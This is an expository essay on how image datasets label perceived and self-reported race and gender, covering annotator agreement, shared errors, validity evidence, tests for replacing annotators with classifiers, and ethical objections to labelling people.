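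Finding a picture online does not prove fraud, because people post pictures of themselves. But if a submitter used a stranger's picture, the "self-reported" ancestry and pronouns describe the wrong person or are guesses. Photographing participants in person would make this fraud harder, but the pictures would be less varied.

Meta's Casual Conversations datasets also come from people who agreed to take part, and include self-reported labels. The first covers 3,011 people, all in North America. The second covers 5,567 people, mostly in Asia and Latin America, with none from Africa or Europe. FHIBE has fewer people but covers all these regions, with almost 45% of its pictures from Africa.

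### How self-reports compare with outside labels

The closest comparison in FHIBE is for apparent skin tone. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) compares the labels that two recruitment companies delivered with those of three experts working for Sony. It uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels two sources share divided by the number of distinct labels that either source used. For an attribute with one label per picture, a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0. The averages for apparent skin tone were 0.53 and 0.48, so about half of the labels matched. For head hairstyle, the averages were 0.77 and 0.83.

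This doesn't necessarily mean that people see their own skin differently from how others do. When both companies had the same 70 pictures labelled again, their skin tone labels had a similarity of only 0.55. Outside annotators therefore disagreed with one another nearly as often as the experts disagreed with the delivered labels. Checkers may also have changed some of the self-reports before the experts' comparison. Measuring the effect of self-reporting would require comparing each participant's original answer with several independent outside labels.

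The same supplement gives similarities of 0.98 to 1.00 for ancestry and 1.00 for pronouns. Hutiri and Hoag explain that checkers could not change these answers and that no reliability test was possible. The scores therefore probably come from copying the participants' answers, and they are not evidence that strangers can recognise ancestry or pronouns from a picture.

Xiang and colleagues compared classifiers with the self-reported pronouns. Given the option of a gender-neutral description, CLIP chose it with a probability of 0.69 for people who used "he" and 0.38 for people who used "she". It also often misgendered people whose hair did not fit a gender stereotype, such as long-haired people who used "he". BLIP-2 made about five times as many pronoun errors for people who used "she" as for people who used "he".

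CLIP's neutral answers could badly distort a count even if all its gendered labels were right. Suppose a dataset has 100 people who use "he" and 100 who use "she". At CLIP's rates, 31 of the first group and 62 of the second would receive a gendered label. An auditor who ignored the neutral answers would then count two thirds of the remaining people as women.

No annotators guessed the gender of the same people, so the comparison measures CLIP's validity for predicting pronouns, but not its agreement with people.

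### Which answer to use

Perceived race is a better measure than self-identified race for studying how hosts treat guests. Suppose 100 guests identify as Black, but hosts take ten of them for white and treat them accordingly. If bookings fail three percentage points more often for guests whom hosts see as Black, comparing guests by self-identified race would show a gap of only 2.7 points. Asking guests about their race would also leave out those who did not answer.

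The main objection is that people may perceive the same person's race differently. A guest may look Latina to one host and white to another, so no single label describes how both perceive her. Using several annotators would reveal such cases, and choosing annotators who resemble the hosts would make their labels more relevant. The annotators would also need to see only what hosts see when deciding whether to accept a guest. Project Lighthouse uses one annotator per guest and shows that annotator a photo the host has not seen when making this decision, so its labels only approximate hosts' perceptions.

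Self-report is better when the question is about identity, such as whether a system misgenders transgender or non-binary people. It is also useful for studying inequality that does not depend on how someone looks today. For example, it could show whether people who identify as Black book fewer stays, whether because past treatment left them with fewer reviews or for some other reason.

People who self-report can also check their own answers. Guests in Project Lighthouse cannot see or correct the race an annotator gave them, because Airbnb deliberately destroys the link between the label and the account to anonymise the data. Airbnb includes eligible users unless they turn off the use of their photo and name, whereas FHIBE includes only people who agreed in advance.

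Self-reports are not available for web collections such as LAION-400M or for generated images. An auditor also cannot assume that a classifier's error rates on FHIBE apply to web pictures. People in FHIBE are usually closer to the camera and nearer the centre of the picture. On a measure of visual variety, FHIBE scored 69.6, compared with 86.2 for COCO and 151.2 for MIAP. Many of the computer vision models that Xiang and colleagues tested did better on FHIBE than on web collections, so its pictures may be easier.

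Collecting both perceived and self-reported labels for the same people would show how much the choice of reference matters. If Airbnb asked a sample of guests for their race and found a larger gap by perceived race than by self-identified race, the result would be evidence that how guests look affects their treatment. Annotators could also label perceived race and gender in FHIBE to show whether CLIP's errors resemble those of people. But this would require the kind of guesses about participants that Xiang and colleagues created the dataset to avoid.

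## Whether human labels can serve as the gold standard

Researchers who score a classifier against human labels treat those labels as correct. Calderon and colleagues use the term "gold labels" only for labels produced by a rigorous process, such as consensus among experts. They assume that researchers usually lack such labels and approximate them by combining the answers of several annotators. For race and gender, how good that approximation is depends on what the labels are meant to measure.

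### Why labels of perception seem valid by definition

If an annotator labels a man in a photograph Latino, her label seems to be right as a record of perceived race even if he identifies as White, because nobody knows better than she does how he looked to her. Her label could be wrong only if she clicked the wrong button. On this argument, human labels of perception are valid by definition, and any classifier that disagrees with them is wrong.

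The argument is sound, but it shows only that each label records one annotator's perception. An auditor who reports that 62% of the people in a dataset appear White usually means that they would appear White to viewers in general, or to a particular group such as employers. This assumes that the annotators saw the people as those viewers would. The assumption can be wrong because of who the annotators are, what the researchers told them or which categories they could choose.

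In the COCO study, 77% of the workers were White. Workers had to match the answers that five people, including one of the researchers, had set for the test pictures. This rule removed careless workers, but if some of the test pictures were ambiguous, it also removed workers who saw gender or skin colour differently from those five people.

Even sensible instructions can move labels away from ordinary perception. The guidance for MIAP warned annotators against relying on stereotypes such as short hair. An employer glancing at a photograph has no such guidance, so MIAP's labels may be fairer than the employer's impression but less accurate as a record of it. The list of categories can also change the labels, because a viewer who would have called someone "mixed" or "Brazilian" has to choose one of the races listed.

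Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are imperfect because they may differ from a person's identity, force people into discrete groups and depend on the annotators' perceptions. Citing a 2020 paper by Hanna and colleagues, they add that their method treats one version of observed race as fixed.

A narrower claim is easier to defend. If an audit reports how a particular group of online workers perceived people's race when given seven categories to choose from, those workers' labels are the right standard, apart from accidental errors. If it reports how the people look to employers, it needs evidence that the workers and employers see them alike.

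### How annotators can agree and both be wrong

High agreement between annotators does not show that their labels match how the people pictured describe themselves. Suppose two annotators sort photographs of 1,000 people into two categories. Judged against those people's own descriptions, both annotators mislabel the same 50 people, and each mislabels 20 others whom the other annotator labels correctly. The annotators agree on 960 people, including the 50 they both mislabeled.

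| Photographs | Annotator A | Annotator B | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | Right | Right | Yes |
| 50 | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |
| 20 | Wrong | Right | No |
| 20 | Right | Wrong | No |

The annotators agree on 960 of 1,000 photographs, but each labels only 930 correctly. If the two categories are equally common, kappa is about 0.92, which most researchers would consider excellent.

Agreement is so high partly because the annotators share errors. If each annotator were still right 93% of the time but their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only five photographs, and they would agree on 87%. An auditor with the self-reports could check for shared errors by counting the photographs that both annotators got wrong. Finding 50 where chance predicts five would show that the same thing misled both annotators.

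*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. The errors that only one annotator makes here could be random, and more annotators would remove them. If a third annotator mislabels the same 50 people and 20 whom the others labeled correctly, the majority label is right for 950 photographs. If every further annotator also mislabels those 50, the majority label can't be right for more than 95% of the photographs.

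Discarding disputed photographs doesn't help much either. Removing the 40 on which the first two annotators differ raises their agreement to 100%, but 50 of the remaining 960 labels are still wrong. Girrbach and colleagues kept only the training pictures that three models labelled alike, and that rule has the same limitation.

A classifier trained on the labels can repeat the 50 errors if the mislabeled people share a trait it can learn, such as light skin. If it always reproduces the three annotators' majority label, it scores 100% against that label and 95% against self-report. A classifier that matched every self-report would score only 95% against the majority label, so an auditor who used the human labels as the gold standard would wrongly choose the first classifier.

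In an audit of perception, the 50 labels need not be errors, because most viewers may see those people as the annotators did. But the same problem can arise with a standard other than self-report. If the annotators are students and the auditor is interested in landlords' perceptions, 50 people may look White to nearly all the students and Latino to nearly all the landlords, and agreement among the students could not reveal the difference.

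### What evidence of validity would look like

Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid. They treat validity as a matter of degree. The table applies their list to labels of perceived race.

| Kind of validity | Question | A possible check on perceived-race labels |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Look through a sample of labelled pictures |
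| Content | Does the measure cover what it should, and only that? | Compare the categories and instructions with how the intended viewers judge people |
| Convergent | Does it match established measures of the same thing? | Collect labels from a separate sample of the intended viewers |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | See whether one person's label changes with the lighting |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that were not used to make it? | See whether the labels predict how the intended viewers treat people |
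| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded hypotheses? | See whether the labels reproduce an established finding about discrimination |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Ask whom the labels could harm if someone published or misused them |

This list does not include agreement between annotators. Jacobs and Wallach also leave it out of their account of reliability, because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. This reason is hard to accept for image labels, because people do the measuring. Their main test of reliability is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, but studies of race labels seldom report this. Maluleke and colleagues showed workers some faces twice, but only faces with obvious answers.

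Most comparisons between classifiers and people offer convergent evidence, meaning that one measure agrees with another measure of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this can give "a false sense of security" if nobody has properly validated the other measure. Their example is COMPAS, software that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend, using new arrests as a substitute for new crimes. Its scores would probably match those of other software that uses arrests this way, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people. A classifier that matches crowd labels may likewise share the crowd's errors.

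Predictive evidence is harder to collect but more informative, because it comes from outside the labelling process. Jacobs and Wallach describe health software that used patients' expected costs to decide who most needed extra care. When researchers looked at patients' health, they found that Black and White patients with the same expected costs were not equally healthy. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs had been lower for the same needs. The researchers would not have found the difference in health by comparing one cost forecast with another.

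For perceived race, the corresponding test is whether labels predict treatment. If an auditor had crowd labels and classifier labels for the same rental applicants, the better measure of landlords' perceptions would probably be whichever labels better predicted whom landlords turned away, after adjusting for income and other differences. The classifier could outperform the crowd on this test, which it cannot do when the crowd's labels are the standard.

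Jacobs and Wallach prefer self-reports for race and gender, but self-reports can be inaccurate for some purposes. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, though men did so more often and by a larger amount. People are the best authority on their own identity, but the form they fill in may lack the category they would choose.

### Keeping every answer

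Researchers can keep the whole distribution of annotators' answers instead of reducing it to a majority label. Suppose each of 100 faces would look White to 60% of viewers and Latino to the other 40%. With enough annotators, a majority vote would label all 100 faces White, while the full distribution would show that 40% of the answers were "Latino".

That total would be the same if everyone saw the same 60 people as White and the same 40 as Latino, so the auditor also has to report how divided the answers were for each picture.

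An auditor needs far more labels to measure how annotators split on each face than to measure the split across a whole set of faces. Suppose 60% of annotators would label each of 1,000 faces "White" and 40% would choose something else. If the annotators answer independently, three labels per face would usually put the overall share of other labels within about two percentage points of 40%. But all three annotators would choose "White" for about 22% of the faces, which would then look unambiguous. The multiracial faces in the Chicago database had about 57 labels each, enough to show a split clearly. Collecting that many for the 35,347 people in PHASE would take about two million labels, compared with 106,000 for three labels each.

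A distribution of labels cannot reveal errors that all the annotators share. In the example with 1,000 photographs, the annotators all gave the same wrong answer for 50 people, so the distribution would show full agreement on them. It also describes only the annotators who took part, so if nearly all of them are White Americans, a 60–40 split mainly reflects disagreement among White Americans.

### Reporting results by annotator group

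Another option is to publish separate results for each group of annotators, because a pooled figure doesn't show how the groups differ. For example, if four fifths of the annotators are White and label 10% of the people in a dataset Latino, and the rest are Latino and label 15%, the pooled figure is 11%.

Using three annotators from each of FairFace's seven racial groups would require 21 labels per picture instead of three. An auditor who needs only totals can save money by giving each group of annotators its own random sample of the pictures. Researchers also have to ask annotators about their backgrounds, which seems feasible because 97.3% of the COCO workers who were asked gave their race. Recruiting enough people is harder, and the study of dating profiles had only five men.

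Zhao and colleagues instead compared pairs of workers, as they did for gender. Two workers' skin tone ratings differed by an average of 0.870 if the workers were of the same race and 0.857 if they were not, so race seemed to make little difference. But 77% of the workers were White, so most same-race pairs must have been two White workers, and the averages are little help in judging how the smaller groups rated people. Separate totals for each group would have shown this directly.

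Which group's perception should be the standard depends on the purpose of the audit, even when the results are good for every group. In a study of housing, for example, landlords' perceptions matter, whatever other people see. Reporting results separately for each group also treats its members as alike, and it cannot reveal an error that all the groups share.

### Testing whether a classifier can replace an annotator

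The annotator replacement test of Calderon and colleagues keeps each person's labels separate instead of combining them into one reference label, and it needs few human labels. But they prove that a model that always gives the majority answer gets the best possible score. Such a model ties with the left-out annotator when that person agrees with the majority, and otherwise matches more of the remaining annotators than that person does.

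The test therefore cannot detect errors that the annotators share. In the example of the three annotators who mislabelled the same 50 people, a classifier that copies their majority label does at least as well as the annotator left out on all 1,000 photographs, while a classifier that matches every self-report does so on only 950. The test would rank the classifier with 50 errors above the one with none.

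A classifier can also pass while mislabeling everyone in a small group. Calderon and colleagues suggest letting a model fall short of the annotators by up to 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts. Suppose three crowdworkers agree that five of 100 people look Latino and the other 95 look White. A classifier that labels all 100 White falls short of each worker by 0.05, so it passes.

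The researchers know about this weakness and propose giving more weight to rare labels. The five Latino faces together would then count as much as the 95 White ones, and the classifier would fail. Auditors of race labels should use this version, since most image collections contain far more people who look White than people of any other group.

In simulations, Calderon and colleagues also found that adding categories made the test easier to pass when annotators' kappa was about 0.4 or below. The model and the left-out annotator often both failed to match any of the other annotators, and the test counted this as a tie. Race labels in PHASE, with eight categories and a kappa of 0.41, come close to these conditions. Calderon and colleagues advise using a smaller allowance in such cases and also reporting how often the model matches the majority.

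None of the ten datasets they used concerns perceived race or gender. Two contain images, one of skin lesions and the other of abstract shapes, so the results do not show how easily models would pass the test with images of faces.

Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to annotators from minority groups on tasks where people legitimately disagree. They also call for methods that test how well a model represents a range of opinions. An auditor could use the weights to reflect a decision about whose perception matters, but would have to make that decision independently of the test.

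### The objection to labelling people at all

All these methods assume that someone should be labelling strangers by race and gender. Critics object that the practice is harmful even when the labels are consistent.

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examines automatic gender recognition, software that infers gender from photographs or video. According to Vice, Keyes reviewed 58 papers from 30 years of facial recognition research. Researchers treated gender as binary more than 90% of the time and as unchangeable more than 70% of the time. In research specifically about gender, they treated it as purely physiological more than 80% of the time. Keyes argued that this model "fundamentally erases transgender people" and recommended alternatives to the technology.

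Such software can also do direct harm. *Facing Identity* (2024) describes Giggle, an online platform that used face recognition to check that users were women before admitting them. Any woman the software labelled male, whether transgender or not, would be shut out.

In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) studied the documentation of 92 image databases used in facial analysis. The vast majority cited no source for their race and gender categories and did not describe how annotators had applied them. The paper connects these databases with older systems for classifying people, such as those of apartheid South Africa, and with software in China trained to pick out people who look Uyghur. A classifier built to count people by ethnicity could also be used to identify members of a particular ethnic group.

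Critics want different things. Scheuerman and colleagues ask database creators to document their decisions and take the history of the categories seriously, which is compatible with labelling. They describe the 2020 paper by Hanna and colleagues as proposing a "critical race methodology" for machine learning that is better suited to the complexity of race. Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021) go further in *Auto Essentialism*. They present gender in automated facial analysis as an extension of colonialism, an objection that greater accuracy would not answer.

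The usual reply is that measuring unequal treatment of groups requires knowing who belongs to them. Scheuerman and colleagues themselves cite Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that commercial services misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women much more often than that of other people. That finding required labels for both gender and skin tone. Using their own labels, Zhao and colleagues estimated that people writing captions for COCO mentioned race for 0.54% of people who appeared Black and 0.03% of people who appeared White, a ratio of 18 to one.

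Girrbach and colleagues make a similar case for labelling LAION-400M. They write that the link between training data and biased models had largely been "an assumption rather than a measurement". In their labels, people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. A linear model predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion based on how often each gender appeared with particular words.

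This reply justifies using labels to count people, but not to make decisions about them. A wrong label hardly changes a total, and an auditor can estimate the error rate and correct for it, whereas a wrong label at Giggle excludes a woman from the platform. An auditor can also reduce the risk to the people pictured by deleting individual labels after counting them, or by restricting access to them. Girrbach and colleagues consider releasing their labels only on request, to people who acknowledge the ethical concerns.

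The reply also doesn't always justify labelling everyone. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate a group's share of a dataset to within about one percentage point, so an auditor who wants only the overall shares has little reason to label 200 million people. Larger samples are needed for small groups and for rare combinations, such as one group appearing with words about crime.

The reply is weakest for people whom the categories leave out. Keyes's objection also concerns validity here, because an audit that sorts everyone into men and women cannot show that a system treats non-binary people badly, and readers may take its results to mean that there is no such problem.

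Jacobs and Wallach would extend this caution to inferred labels in general. They call inferring race or gender "fraught" even after careful checks, and argue that people should not use a measurement where its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold. Auditors can rarely ask the people in web photographs about their race or gender. Following the advice strictly would avoid the harm of labelling these strangers, but it would also have prevented auditors from measuring the association between Black-appearing people and crime-related content in LAION-400M.
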